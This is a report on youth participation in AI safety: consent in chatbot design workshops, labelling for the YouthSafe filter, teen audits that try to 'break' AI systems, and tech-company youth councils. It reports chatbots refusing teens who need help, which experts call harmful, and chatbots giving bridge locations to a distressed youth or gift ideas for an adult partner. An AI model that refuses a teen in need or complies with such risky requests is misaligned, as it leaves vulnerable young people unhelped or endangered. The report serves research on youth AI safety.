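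Parental consent also affects who takes part. Georgia Tech's *Parental Permission Document for Enrolling Minors in a Research Study*, for a project on designing a chatbot for adolescent mental health, rightly tells parents that the decision is theirs and their child's. But a teen who wants to join has to show a parent a form with "Adolescent Mental Health" in the project's title. This may be no problem for teens who already see a therapist, but teens who use a chatbot because nobody at home knows they are struggling could reveal that by asking for permission.

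A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one teen in five would be worse off if a chatbot alerted their parents, and that these teens are only a quarter as likely as the others to get permission. Their share of the workshop would be

(0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.059

or about 6% instead of 20%. The chance that a group of twelve includes none of them would be 0.941¹², or about 48%. Without the screening it would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. The workshop could then approve automatic alerts unanimously, and nobody in the room would know why others might object.

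An ethics board can sometimes waive the requirement for a guardian's permission. Northwestern's board did so for the Roo study because asking for it could put LGBTQ+ minors at risk. To protect participants without it, the researchers held a video call with each teen, assessed whether minors could understand what they were agreeing to, and allowed pseudonyms. Staff moderated the server, and a licensed clinical psychologist led the research. But a parent who doesn't know about a study can't notice that it is upsetting their child. A waiver is much easier to justify for a discussion of a sexual-health chatbot than for a workshop in which teens describe their own suicidal thoughts.

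Participants in the Roo study received 30 dollars a month in gift cards for active participation and could earn up to 200 dollars a year for optional activities. Payment recognises that the teens' work benefits an organisation, and it makes taking part easier for teens who would otherwise need a paid job. But a teen who needs the money may stay in a discussion that has become distressing, so organisers should also pay those who leave early or skip a question.

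Workshops can protect participants by letting them talk about somebody else. Guan and colleagues used characters like Ashley partly so that nobody had to disclose their own problems. Participants could skip any activity, and the researchers who led the sessions were all under 25. *Partnering With Teens With Past Suicide‐Related Crises* describes stronger precautions for online workshops with six and then five adolescents aged 13 to 17. At least two facilitators with clinical training attended every meeting. Teens could speak, type in a chat or move cards on a shared whiteboard, and a facilitator could take someone into a separate room for help. The teens also acted out written dialogues and built storyboards, so they could criticise a line without explaining which of their own experiences made it sound wrong.

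Facilitators also have to decide what they will do if a participant says something alarming. A workshop on parental alerts therefore needs its own rule for when to alert someone, and teens should hear it before the discussion starts. If they think the rule is unfair, their objections would be a good first topic.

Some researchers avoid the danger by leaving out the people most at risk. *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* recruited 14- to 17-year-olds who had experienced depression but excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts. The researchers wanted 48 participants and found 14, none of them boys. Others start with adults. Because the subject was sensitive, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 people aged 18 to 24 in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, and they plan to adapt the workshop for younger teens. *Young people's perceptions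 and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) studied people aged 18 to 30. Each decision is understandable, but a company that cited these studies as evidence of what minors want from a chatbot in a crisis would be relying on the views of adults and of teens who were not suicidal.

### Small groups and imagined conversations

Five Dutch teenagers are too few to settle whether chatbots should offer peer stories, but even a small workshop can find problems. If a flaw affects one user in ten, and any affected user would notice it, a random group of 15 has about a 79% chance of including someone who can point it out (1 − 0.9¹⁵). But real groups are not random. The tutorial *Building EVA (Educación, Vinculación, y Autoayuda)*, which describes a chatbot for adolescents living with HIV, recommends choosing advisers who were especially engaged and spoke openly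 in earlier focus groups. Such advisers make discussions more productive, but they may also be the least likely to know what it is like to tell a chatbot something they could not say to a person.

Many workshops also ask participants about imagined situations. A 15-year-old discussing Ashley with a friendly researcher in the afternoon may sincerely want the chatbot to refer her to a counsellor, but dismiss the same referral when upset at two in the morning. Researchers can get closer to real use. In *Exploring AI Companions Together* (Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2026), families investigated Character.AI together before recommending designs for tools that help parents guide teens' use of AI companions. However, few teens will show a parent everything they do with a companion. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used excerpts from real conversations between young people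 and AI companions, but showed them to parents and experts. Teens could also review suitable excerpts, and in a youth audit they can test the system itself.

Few of the resulting designs reach the companies whose chatbots most teens use. The learners in Ozturk's workshops wrote rules for a teaching tool, so their rules did not affect the chatbots they use at home. Roo changed because Planned Parenthood owned it and a member of its digital content staff helped analyse the teens' comments, but the organisation postponed the larger requests, including a new menu and a more advanced AI model. A company such as OpenAI could use the 11 rules from the Dutch study without holding a workshop, since each comes with a test message and a description of a good reply. Its engineers could run the messages through ChatGPT in an afternoon, but they would still need teens to judge whether the replies were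 good.

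## Teenagers and adults as judges of what an AI says to young people

A rule such as "do not encourage emotional dependence" leaves open which replies break it. Engineers usually settle this by having people label pieces of conversation safe or unsafe, so the labellers decide part of what the rule means. The engineers then use the labels to train a filter or to build a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for scoring models. If the labellers mark "I missed you today" as unsafe, a filter trained on their labels will tend to block it, and if they mark it as safe, teens will keep seeing it, even if the rule was meant to prevent such replies.

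### From a conversation to a filter

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, describe how they built a filter for risky exchanges between young people and chatbots. Eleven teens and four people aged 18 to 21 donated chats from services such as ChatGPT, Character.AI and Snapchat's assistant. Teens could take part at every later step too:

| Step | What the YouthSafe researchers did | What a teen could do |
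|---|---|---|
| Collect conversations | Obtained 344 chats from 15 young people, who chose what to share | Donate chats, as these young people did |
| Divide them | Cut the chats into 3,999 snippets of one exchange each | Say how much of the earlier conversation a judge needs to see |
| Define the harms | Expanded an existing list of 84 risks to 91 | Add missing harms and dispute others |
| Label | Marked 918 snippets as unsafe | Label their own chats or other teens' |
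| Fill the gaps | Had a language model write more conversations for each risk | Point out lines that no teenager would type |
| Train and score | Compared filters with the labels | Review the filter's mistakes |

The young people controlled what they handed over, which was the right way to treat them but probably kept out the chats they would least like an adult to read. A specialist in youth digital safety, a specialist in AI and an undergraduate with experience of AI ethics research labelled the snippets. They first labelled 15% of them independently, and their agreement on what was unsafe reached 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that they understood the definitions in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the definitions were right.

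Some of the risk definitions are debatable. During the labelling, the researchers added seven risks to the list, including a chatbot introducing sexual undertones unprompted and a chatbot giving relationship advice. Few teens would dispute the first, but a 16-year-old who had asked how to apologise to a girlfriend might not see the answer as a risk.

The definitions also affect how well a filter scores. Yu and colleagues used the F1 measure, which combines the share of flagged snippets that the labellers had called unsafe with the share of unsafe snippets that the filter flagged. OpenAI's moderation filter scored 0.09, the best existing filter 0.73, and YouthSafe 0.88. But a filter designed to catch violence and self-harm would do badly on a test that counts relationship advice, even if it caught everything it was designed to catch. YouthSafe also had the advantage of training on the same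 kind of material. At most a third of the benchmark's 12,449 snippets came from real chats. The low scores are still a good reason to doubt that general filters protect teens, though part of the gap comes from different definitions of harm.

### Teens as testers

In a youth audit, teens look for the problems themselves. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search bar suggestions. Breaking meant getting an output they considered wrong, disagreed with or thought could hurt someone. After the first round, the teens had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, then did a second round about half as long as the first.

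All 17 teens found something. One who crocheted noticed that the stitches in an AI-generated garment were not real stitches, and another who knew a lot about sharks noticed that a shark was the wrong species. Two teens at separate tables tried "brain rot", a term one of them said only people her age use. A 14-year-old typed "why is my" into the search bar and was uncomfortable when it suggested a phrase about a wife yelling. Few adult testers would have thought of all these.

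The lesson changed what they looked for:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about identity, such as race or gender | 11% | 48% |
| Prompts on controversial topics | 29% | 14% |
| Prompts that checked a fact | 17% | 5% |
| Problems that the teens identified as harmful bias | 35% | 70% |
| Problems that they identified as misinformation | 40% | 23% |

Solyst and colleagues take the shift as evidence that the teens had begun to think about AI's social effects as well as its technical faults. But the lesson had shown them biased pictures of weddings and secretaries, so they may have looked for more of what they had just seen, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out. When the teens then used a reporting tool that came with examples such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow", every report was about identity. The researchers concede that this kind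 of support can narrow what teens look for. A company that wants to find unknown problems should let teens test the product first and give the lesson afterwards.

The researchers agreed with the teens in all 32 cases where a teen had written in the first log that the AI was broken, and they saw harm in 19 of the 20 reports from the tool. The teens therefore raised very few false alarms, but we don't know how much they missed, because nobody reviewed the outputs they had passed as fine. The high agreement also suggests that these teens were useful mainly for finding problems, since adults could recognise nearly all of them once somebody pointed them out.

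Most of the teens wanted their reports to go to the people who had made the AI. Suggestions included grouping similar reports so that developers could fix the problems faster, ranking reports by how harmful users thought they were and then checking those ratings, and holding a public vote on the reports. One participant expected companies to do nothing because "they just want money". A company could answer that suspicion by publishing the grouped reports with the fix for each, which would also let outsiders trace what had changed.

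These audits didn't cover the subjects that matter most in rules for minors. The researchers told the teens not to enter anything inappropriate for school, which was sensible but ruled out most tests about sex, drugs or self-harm. Even with milder material, surprise and disgust were the most common feelings in the reports, though the open-ended rounds were playful, with a lot of laughing. Most participants were girls with some background in computing, and none tested a chatbot's advice.

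Teens can also audit things they have built. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teens aged 14 and 15 spent two weeks designing machine-learning applications and auditing them. *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design* (Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a two-hour session in which three teenagers aged 16 to 18 advised six computer science teachers and a group of researchers on lessons about auditing. In the paper's terms, an adviser differs from an informant in having recognised expertise, which gives the feedback some authority. The three teenagers had gained that expertise by carrying out their own audits, and the organisers paid them by the hour.

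The session depended on years of preparation. The teenagers had been attending the researchers' workshops since 2021 or 2022, and a science-centre educator they knew invited them. An earlier project on school lessons had separated students from teachers during some activities so that the adults would not silence them, whereas Noh and colleagues deliberately put everyone together. The group was designing lessons, not an AI product, but a company could use the same arrangement for its labelling guidelines. It could hire a few teenagers who had already audited its chatbot to go through the definitions with the people who wrote them. Their experience would make them unlike typical users, which would not matter for this job.

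### What parents and professionals want

In several recent studies, adults rather than teens judged what an AI said to young people. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, researchers interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology about conversation excerpts donated by Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to react to single events, so they considered a conversation high-risk after one mention of suicide or a bit of flirting. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence.

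This difference affects the labelling because each YouthSafe snippet contains only one exchange. A labeller cannot tell from it whether a mention of self-harm is the first or the fifth, so they can judge as the parents did but not as the experts did.

Parents and experts also disagreed about when an AI should alert parents. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to be told "even if it's the most minor conversation". Experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, though they did not agree on where a crisis begins. One would report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would, while another would suggest a hotline first and notify parents if the mentions became a pattern. ChatGPT may already wait for something like a pattern, if the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers were right about why alerts failed in their tests. One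 expert predicted that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents. The interviews were only with adults, so teenagers could not say whether this was true.

The adults also disagreed about romantic role-play. Twelve participants accepted mild forms of it for teens under certain conditions, some because they thought it lets a teen practice a relationship without hurting anyone. Six rejected it for everyone under 18. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT also prohibit it for anyone under 18, so most of the panel was more permissive than the company. When a company says it consulted experts, readers therefore learn little about a rule unless the company also explains which experts it followed.

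Both groups disliked flat refusals and preferred what the researchers call a soft stop, in which the chatbot changes direction without ending the conversation. For example, one participant imagined a fictional hero who remembers his honour, buttons his shirt and leaves the room. The participant said a refusal would be a "buzzkill". Others worried that a refusal would make a teen more curious and send them to look elsewhere.

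The objection to refusals is more serious when a teen needs help. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 professionals who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers showed each professional two or three messages from an imagined child, with two real chatbot answers to each message. They had prompted a language model to write the messages about the kinds of harm found in documented cases of abuse, neglect and online exploitation. The professionals thought a refusal could do harm, because a teen who already believes nobody will help may take it as confirmation and stop asking. Many benchmarks, however, count a refusal as a safe answer.

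They were just as worried about chatbots that answered too readily. In one scenario, a young person who had failed a test asked where to find high bridges, and a chatbot gave locations. In another, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. A filter for forbidden content might not catch either answer.

What the professionals wanted instead was fairly consistent:

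- The chatbot should ask about the situation before giving advice.
- It should name the danger in words a child understands.
- It should put the most important point first and keep the answer short.
- It should lead the user to a person who can help, and be open about its own limits.

Several professionals warned that "talk to your parents" is dangerous advice if a parent is the problem. When a chatbot suggested speaking to the child's mother, one professional endorsed the idea and another thought it could be very risky. They wanted the chatbot to suggest local services, but some did not want it to ask children where they live. One similarly proposed that the chatbot list what is available at each age so that users need not reveal theirs.

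Some of their objections were predictions about how young readers would react. One professional thought that a teen who did not see a relationship as abusive would never call a number with "sexual assault" in its name, and that telling children that school staff must report abuse would scare them away from seeking help. These predictions are plausible, and a company could test them by asking teens to compare several versions of the same referral, though most of those teens would not be in an abusive relationship.

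Cha and colleagues chose professionals partly because it is hard to study vulnerable young people directly. Requiring parental consent tends to exclude those at highest risk, as it can in design workshops. Young people may also hide sensitive facts if nobody can promise confidentiality, and real conversations are hard to obtain. Parents are an unreliable substitute because they may not want the same things as their children, for instance on privacy. These are good reasons to ask social workers, but they mostly know young people who have reached a service, and a teen who confides only in a chatbot may never meet one. The researchers treat the professionals' view as one of several needed.

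Other experts have tried to make such judgements a matter of degree. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a two-day workshop at which people from industry, child-safety organisations and universities rated how strongly a chatbot behaves like a person or a friend. Groups wrote two answers to a teen whose best friend was jealous. Both gave the same practical advice, but in one the chatbot also claimed to have gone through jealousy "at your age". Judges can use such pairs to assess the false claim to a shared past separately from the good advice. Neugnot-Cerioli also insists that children's participation should be "meaningful, not symbolic". Young people had some input into the wider project, but the workshop participants were industry and child experts, although teens could rate the same pairs in an hour.

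### The same messages, judged twice

Before chatbots became the main worry, researchers had already compared young people's labels with other people's, with much of the work using private Instagram messages. For *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), young people reviewed 32,055 of their own conversations and marked 2,515 (about 8%) as risky. They also labeled individual messages by type and level of risk, and rated about 13% of the flagged messages high-risk. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) found that the risks young people reported in a survey fairly closely matched the messages they had flagged. That makes careless flagging less likely, though the survey answers and the flags came from the same people.

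Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024), in *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, had outsiders label the same material. A hundred people aged 13 to 21 donated Instagram conversations and flagged what had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Six undergraduate research assistants then applied the same definition. Between them, the two sides flagged 674 images and other media files:

| | Assistants flagged it | Assistants did not |
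|---|---|---|
| Young person flagged it | 12 | 29 |
| Young person did not | 633 | Not among the 674 |

The assistants flagged almost 16 times as many files as the young people, but missed 29 of the 41 that had bothered the person who sent or received them. A filter trained on the assistants' labels would probably flag many more files than one trained on the young people's labels, and still miss much of what upset the users.

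A simple percentage of agreement would hide this. Suppose that the conversations contained 5,000 media files in all. Both sides would have left 4,326 of them unflagged, so they would have agreed on 4,338, or 86.8%. But two people flagging at random at those rates would agree 86.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

(0.868 − 0.865) ÷ (1 − 0.865) ≈ 0.02

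A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When events are rare, teens and adults can "agree 87% of the time" largely by chance, so anyone reporting that figure should also report how often each group flagged a problem.

The young people were more likely than the assistants to flag harassment aimed at them and unwanted approaches from strangers. The assistants flagged many sexual jokes between friends, and also drinking and marijuana use that the young people had not flagged in their own messages. Age may have little to do with this, since the assistants were between 18 and their early twenties and some were no older than the participants. The main difference was that the young people had been in the conversations and the assistants had not. Two assistants reviewed each conversation, but only one participant did, and that participant may have got tired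 of rereading old messages. The researchers had warned participants not to upload nude images of minors, so some of the most serious material was probably missing.

A Chinese study found disagreement in the other direction, with young people objecting to texts that adults considered harmless. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, asked 66 people aged 13 to 21 to submit hurtful messages they had received, and kept the ones that three adult researchers considered harmless. Each participant also judged 300 texts that adults had labelled as non-toxic in public datasets. Together, the participants marked 3,298 of these as toxic, about one in six if everyone completed the task.

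This doesn't contradict Park's results. Li and colleagues used only texts that adults had passed, so young people could disagree only by objecting to them. The design also can't show how much of the disagreement was generational, because a second group of adults might have objected to some of the same texts. More than half of the participants were 19 to 21, and only five were under 16.

The study is more informative about filters. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, matched the young people's labels 44% of the time, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched them 61% of the time. That was only slightly better than a filter that flagged nearly every text, which reached 57%. Training on the young people's labels raised the match rate of one Chinese model, GLM-4, from 64% to 73%, but lowered that of another, DeepSeek-R1, from 60% to 56%. GPT-4o mostly missed short, indirect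 remarks, such as a comment that everyone knows whether you have worked hard.

Participants also tolerated more from friends than from strangers, but when they found a relative's remark toxic, they tended to rate it as more harmful. A chatbot is neither a friend nor a stranger, so labels from social media may not apply to what it says. A teen might take "You're too sensitive" as a joke from a classmate but be hurt by it from a chatbot they have confided in for months.

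### What a disagreement proves

Whether a label is mistaken depends on what the labeller was asked. If the question is whether a message upset its recipient, the recipient's answer should normally settle it, and a research assistant who flags a rude joke between friends is guessing. Li and colleagues mention earlier research in which teens used the word "drama" for what adults saw as bullying. An adult who reads such an exchange without knowing the people may well misjudge it.

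A teen can, however, be sincere and still wrong about whether a message is dangerous. The 14-year-old with the 33-year-old partner would presumably be happy with a list of gift ideas. A teen who does not flag a stranger's flattery may not have recognised the start of a grooming attempt. The teen's label would be good evidence that the message felt harmless, but it would not show that the message was harmless. Knowing how the message felt is still useful, because a warning would have to persuade someone who sees no problem.

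Asking teens which of two replies they prefer is even riskier. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which teens with more stress and weaker relationships were especially drawn to chatbots that behaved more like friends. A company that trained a model only on teens' preferences could end up rewarding the replies most likely to make these teens dependent.

A labelling form could separate these questions by asking teens what a message means, how it would feel to receive it and what they would do next, and asking clinicians how dangerous it is. Several people from each group should label every example, because teens also disagree with one another. In the Chinese study, older and female participants found more messages toxic. If pairs of adults disagreed on 15% of examples and teen-adult pairs on 17%, there would be little evidence of a generation gap. None of the comparisons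 described here tested a chatbot's replies to teens. The YouthSafe snippets would be an obvious place to start, and the young people who donated them could be the first to label them.

Some disagreements would remain. Suppose a teen types "I'm going to die if I fail maths". Most teen labellers call it a joke, but a clinician is not sure. The chatbot could ask what the user means, as the professionals in Cha's study recommended, so the company would not have to choose between ignoring the message and alerting a parent. A teen in danger may answer that it was a joke, so the clinicians would still have to decide which messages are too serious for the chatbot to accept that answer.

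## Youth councils at technology companies

Most of the teens in design workshops and labelling studies never met anyone who could change a product they use. Youth councils at technology companies are meant to provide that contact. Members meet staff over several months and advise them on products, policies and publicity. Roblox, TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, have published accounts of what their first councils did. These councils dealt mainly with games and social media, but AI companies are beginning to adopt the idea. OpenAI announced a teen council in October 2026. It had not described any role for teens in drafting its earlier Under-18 Principles.

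### How a council works

The details differ between companies, but the process usually goes like this:

1. The company invites applications. Snap asks for short essays and videos about social media, AI and the applicant's views on Snapchat, according to Snap's *Applications Open for Second US Teen Council for Digital Well-Being* (2026).
2. A parent gets involved. Roblox requires parental consent to apply, and the chat platform Discord needs a parent or guardian to help with part of the application, as Discord (2026) told its users.
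3. The company picks the members, sometimes with outside help. Praesidio Safeguarding, a British online-safety agency, helped TikTok choose.
4. Members get something in return. TikTok pays all of them, according to Engadget's *TikTok turns to teenage 'youth council'*. Snap covers travel to a two-day summit and a public closing event. Roblox gave its first members training and certificates, and its later calls for applicants do not mention pay.
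5. Members meet staff, mostly online. Snap holds monthly meetings. Roblox planned two a month for its first council, each lasting one or two hours, according to Sportskeeda's *Roblox launches Teen Council* (2024).
6. Staff take the advice back to their teams. The public record usually stops here.

Companies choose most of the subjects their youth councils discuss. TikTok's council commented on what staff brought to it, but also set its own priorities for 2024, which were teen well-being and inclusion. It also matters which staff attend, because engineers can change the product, while marketing managers are more likely to want help with a campaign. Roblox's 2026 council met leaders from safety, marketing and engineering.

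Companies often seem to show teens a product after deciding to build it but before finishing it. Blum-Ross, TikTok's global head of youth safety by design, writes that the council reviewed products and policies "already in development", and that staff also asked broader questions about what young people wanted to solve. At that point, members can still influence wording and default settings. A council that first saw ChatGPT's parental alerts during development could have asked for a gentler message, but would have had much more trouble persuading OpenAI not to send alerts at all.

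Discord chose its new default settings for teens before it had a teen council to consult. It announced the settings on 9 February 2026, for release from early March, and began recruiting its first Teen Council the same day (Discord, 2026). The council's term was to run from September 2026 to May 2027, according to *How Your Teen’s Voice Can Shape Tech for Good* (2026), a sponsored article by a Discord manager in the magazine of National PTA, an American parent-teacher organisation. Members can suggest changes to the settings.

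### Roblox

When Roblox (2024) announced its first Teen Council, it described the members as "advocates for digital well-being and advisers on civility", so their role included publicity from the start. The company had already held workshops with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Kidscreen's *Roblox turns to users for guidance on civility and safety* (2024) describes the council as a five-month pilot, from March to July 2025, and puts the platform's daily users at 79.5 million.

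Fourteen Americans aged 14 to 17 took part. Roblox (2025) reports that they gave their opinions in four workshops on topics including parental controls, avatar features, the platform's rules and safety tools. If each workshop filled one of the planned meetings, product advice took four to eight hours in total. The members also wrote mental health tips for Roblox's Instagram account and helped make public service announcements. Andres Cuervo, who manages the programme, said it was "all about education and empowerment". That seems accurate, because Roblox's account of the year describes what members learned and made but doesn't name any change to the platform.

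The 2026 council was more involved with the product. It had 20 members aged 14 to 17 from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and Roblox (2026) says they gave input on new chat tools and on two age-based account types, Roblox Kids and Roblox Select. Judging by its name, Roblox Kids is for children younger than anyone on the council. A 15-year-old may remember what was confusing at eight, but Roblox could also ask eight-year-olds, as the University of Maryland's researchers did.

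One member of Roblox's youth council said the group "got to see just how much our feedback impacted the final launch". Roblox doesn't say what the feedback was, so readers can't tell whether it changed the rules on who may chat with whom or only a minor detail, such as the name of a menu.

The guide to the Community Standards, Roblox's rules for its users, is better documented. Council members helped to write it in plain language for younger players, and Roblox then used the same language to simplify the steps for reporting a problem inside a game. This is a traceable change, although Roblox is the only source for it. It is also useful, because a child who doesn't understand the choices on a report form may pick the wrong one or give up. But Roblox says only that members "helped develop" the guide, so outsiders don't know how much of the wording is theirs. Roblox also doesn't report that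 members changed any of the rules themselves.

Roblox has separate bodies for adults. Roblox (2025) announced a Parent Council with up to 40 members, twice as many as the 2026 Teen Council. Another group, described in Roblox's *Community Safety Council*, is for people aged 18 or older who make games or other content for the platform. Its members can take safety concerns directly to the teams responsible for addressing them. Younger players probably need such a channel more, because they are the ones predators on the platform target.

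### TikTok and the question about reports

TikTok's Youth Council first met in December 2023. It had 15 members, aged 15 to 18 according to TikTok (2024) and 14 to 18 according to Blum-Ross, so some may have been adults. They came from nine countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Morocco and the UK. Praesidio, an outside firm, organised and ran the meetings. Using an outside firm may make it easier for a 15-year-old to criticise the app, and the firm's staff should know how to respond if a member becomes upset. However, the public has learned about the meetings mainly from TikTok.

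In its first year the council commented on the screen-time feature, the redesign of TikTok's safety pages for teens, and Family Pairing, which links a parent's account to a teen's. Blum-Ross calls these comments "valuable" but doesn't describe them. The comments on Family Pairing would be useful to AI companies, because ChatGPT's parental controls also depend on linked accounts.

The members asked for information about reporting and blocking at a February 2024 meeting attended by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew. They wanted to understand what happens after somebody reports a video or an account. TikTok published the request but not its answer, and Blum-Ross's review of the first year does not mention the subject.

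Two years later, TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) answered much of what the teens had asked. According to the document, software deals with clear violations, while staff look at new or complicated ones. TikTok does not reveal who reported a violation, and that person can follow the outcome in the app's Safety Center. But TikTok wrote the document because a California law requires social media companies to explain how they respond to reports, and the passage does not credit the council or give the date the tracking feature appeared.

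TikTok may have answered the members privately, or added the feature because they asked for it. The feature may also have existed already without the members finding it, in which case TikTok could have made it easier to find.

### Snap, Discord and advice about AI

Teens on Snap's first American council also discussed reporting abuse. The council had 18 members and finished in 2025 with an event at Snap's office in Washington. Snap's *Concluding our Inaugural Council for Digital Well-Being Program* (2025) describes a panel where members said that many teens hesitate to report abuse because they fear being judged or not believed. They asked for reporting tools that are easy to find and for companies to do more to tell teens that reports are confidential. Other members thought safety campaigns often fail because they look scripted by adults.

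A company could act on any of these points within months. Snap also asked the group for feedback on a tool called My Reports and on The Keys, an online-safety course for families, but its account doesn't mention any resulting change.

Reporting has come up in some form at all three companies. Before reporting something, a teen may want to know who will see the report, what will happen next and whether anyone will take it seriously. Teens may have the same questions about a report button in a chatbot.

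None of these accounts names an AI feature that a council reviewed. The closest example is from TikTok, which told Engadget that its council members influenced an American media literacy campaign that covered AI-generated content. Such a campaign teaches people about AI but doesn't govern how a system behaves. Beauchere and van Koppen (2026) write in *Meet Snap’s 2026 U.S. Council for Digital Well-Being* that Snap's second American council will discuss the rise of AI, but they do not mention Snapchat's own chatbot, My AI. Outside the companies, Digital Wellness Lab (2026) invited students to join its 2026–27 advisory council as "Architects", who share ideas about building AI tools safely and work with industry leaders and others.

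Discord consulted teens before it had its own youth council. For *Building a better place to play and chill together*, it held 30 focus groups and collected ideas from outside organisations, including a youth council run by the online-safety programme NoFiltr. The result was a Teen Charter based on authenticity, inclusivity, privacy and transparency. Discord calls the charter "aspirational", and its separate Community Guidelines still determine what users may do. Discord also says that teens' ideas for safety features "helped shape our product focus", but it doesn't name any.

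Kristelle Lavallee, the Discord manager who wrote the National PTA article, gives a better reason to listen to teenagers than the charter does. At an after-school programme, Lavallee saw teenagers compare the screen-time totals on their phones, which are meant to help people cut down. The highest totals got the loudest cheers, and the winner received a bag of sweets. Few designers would have predicted this, but a company could learn it without a council, as Lavallee did, by spending an afternoon with teenagers.

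### Advisers who are adults

Some bodies with "youth" in their name have no young members. One is YouTube's Youth and Family Advisory Committee, a panel of specialists in child development, digital media, mental health and online learning. YouTube credits it with more specific changes than any of the teen councils can claim. The company and the committee identified types of video that are harmless once but may be bad for some teens who watch many in a row, such as videos that compare idealised bodies. YouTube then spread these videos out in teens' recommendations, and later did the same with videos featuring bad financial advice, delinquent behaviour and cruelty.

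The committee's members may deserve this influence, since a teenager is unlikely to notice the cumulative effect of watching similar videos. But a reader who knows only the committee's name could easily assume that teens had approved the change. Teens' views would also have been useful, for instance on which kinds of video make them feel worse and whether they want YouTube to intervene.

### What the councils changed

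The table below classifies the effects that companies claim or imply by the four levels of influence (asked, heard, traceable change, evidence that the change helped). The Discord entry is based on the company's focus groups and outside advisers because its own council had only just begun.

| Advice | Change | Who attests to it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox members helped to write a plain-language guide to the rules | Roblox reused the language in its reporting steps | Roblox | 3 |
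| Roblox members commented on age-based accounts and chat tools | An unspecified effect on "the final launch" | A member, quoted by Roblox | 2 |
| Roblox's first members discussed parental controls, avatars, rules and safety tools | None named | Roblox | 2 |
| TikTok members stressed educational campaigns | More than ten campaigns planned for 2024; members influenced at least one | TikTok, and its statement to Engadget | 2 |
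| TikTok members reviewed Family Pairing, screen time and the teen safety pages | None named | Blum-Ross | 2 |
| TikTok members asked what happens after a report | Users can follow a report's outcome, but no record links this to the request | TikTok for the request, TikTok for the feature | 2 |
| Snap members reviewed My Reports and The Keys, and asked for easier reporting | None named | Snap | 2 |
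| Teens told Discord how they wanted to feel on the platform | The Teen Charter, which does not replace the rules | Discord | 2 |

TikTok's campaigns stay at level two because they are not rules or product features and the company doesn't say what the members changed. A stricter reader might also give the Roblox guide a lower level, since the only evidence for its rating is one sentence from the company. To reach level four, Roblox would have to show, for example, that more children finish a report or choose the right category with the new wording. It could test this by showing the old and new versions to two random groups of players.

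None of these accounts describes a council stopping a launch or obtaining a change that cost the company revenue. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because companies seldom announce products they abandoned, and a council might be most useful when it talks staff out of a bad idea early. Advice on screen time could well reduce revenue, since teens who spend less time on an app see fewer advertisements. TikTok doesn't say whether its council members wanted stricter limits or whether it refused any.

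Fifteen days after Discord announced age checks for users around the world, it postponed them until the second half of 2026, citing feedback from its users. It wanted to offer more ways to verify age and publish more about the companies that carry out the checks. Its Teen Council did not cause the delay, as Discord was still accepting applications for it. Discord's ordinary users, who can complain in public and leave, so had a more visible effect in two weeks than any of the councils had in a year.

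Better evidence about Roblox may come from the US Senate. In August 2026, Hawley and Durbin (2026), the senior Republican and Democrat on a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation into child safety on the platform. They asked Roblox for its user research on parental controls and any internal estimate of what it would lose by adding obstacles such as parental approval for all purchases by minors. Their letter does not mention the Teen Council, but the first council discussed parental controls, so the documents might include its advice alongside any such estimates.

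The senators also asked why Roblox's new age verification does not apply to chat functions that game developers build. The 2026 council advised on chat tools, and it would be useful to know whether staff raised this gap with the members. If they discussed only Roblox's own chat, the teens could have improved it without addressing one of the risks that most concerned the senators.

### The arithmetic of representation

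Suppose that 5% of teens share a trait that affects how they experience a product, such as a particular disability. If a company drew its members at random, the chance that a council of 15 included none of these teens would be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

or about 46%. For a council of 20, the size of Roblox's in 2026, it would be about 36%. A council would need 59 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

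One member may not be enough either, because a teen who is the only one with a problem may not want to bring it up. A council of 15 has only a 17% chance of including at least two teens with the trait. A product can also fail many groups. With ten traits, each shared by 5% of teens, a random council of 15 would on average have no members from four or five of those groups.

Changing the members every year makes it more likely that someone with the trait will eventually serve. If three councils of 15 are chosen at random, the chance that none of the 45 members has the trait is about 10%. But a company that plans to launch a product in March can't wait for the third council.

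Companies don't choose youth council members at random, but they can correct for some of the resulting bias. TikTok looked for members from different countries and communities, and any company can include both boys and girls. Companies can't ensure the same balance for experiences that applicants keep private, such as having an eating disorder or a violent parent.

Selection can also make a council more likely to leave these teens out. If teens with the trait are half as likely as others to apply and get in, their expected share of members falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and the chance that a council of 15 includes none of them rises to about 68%.

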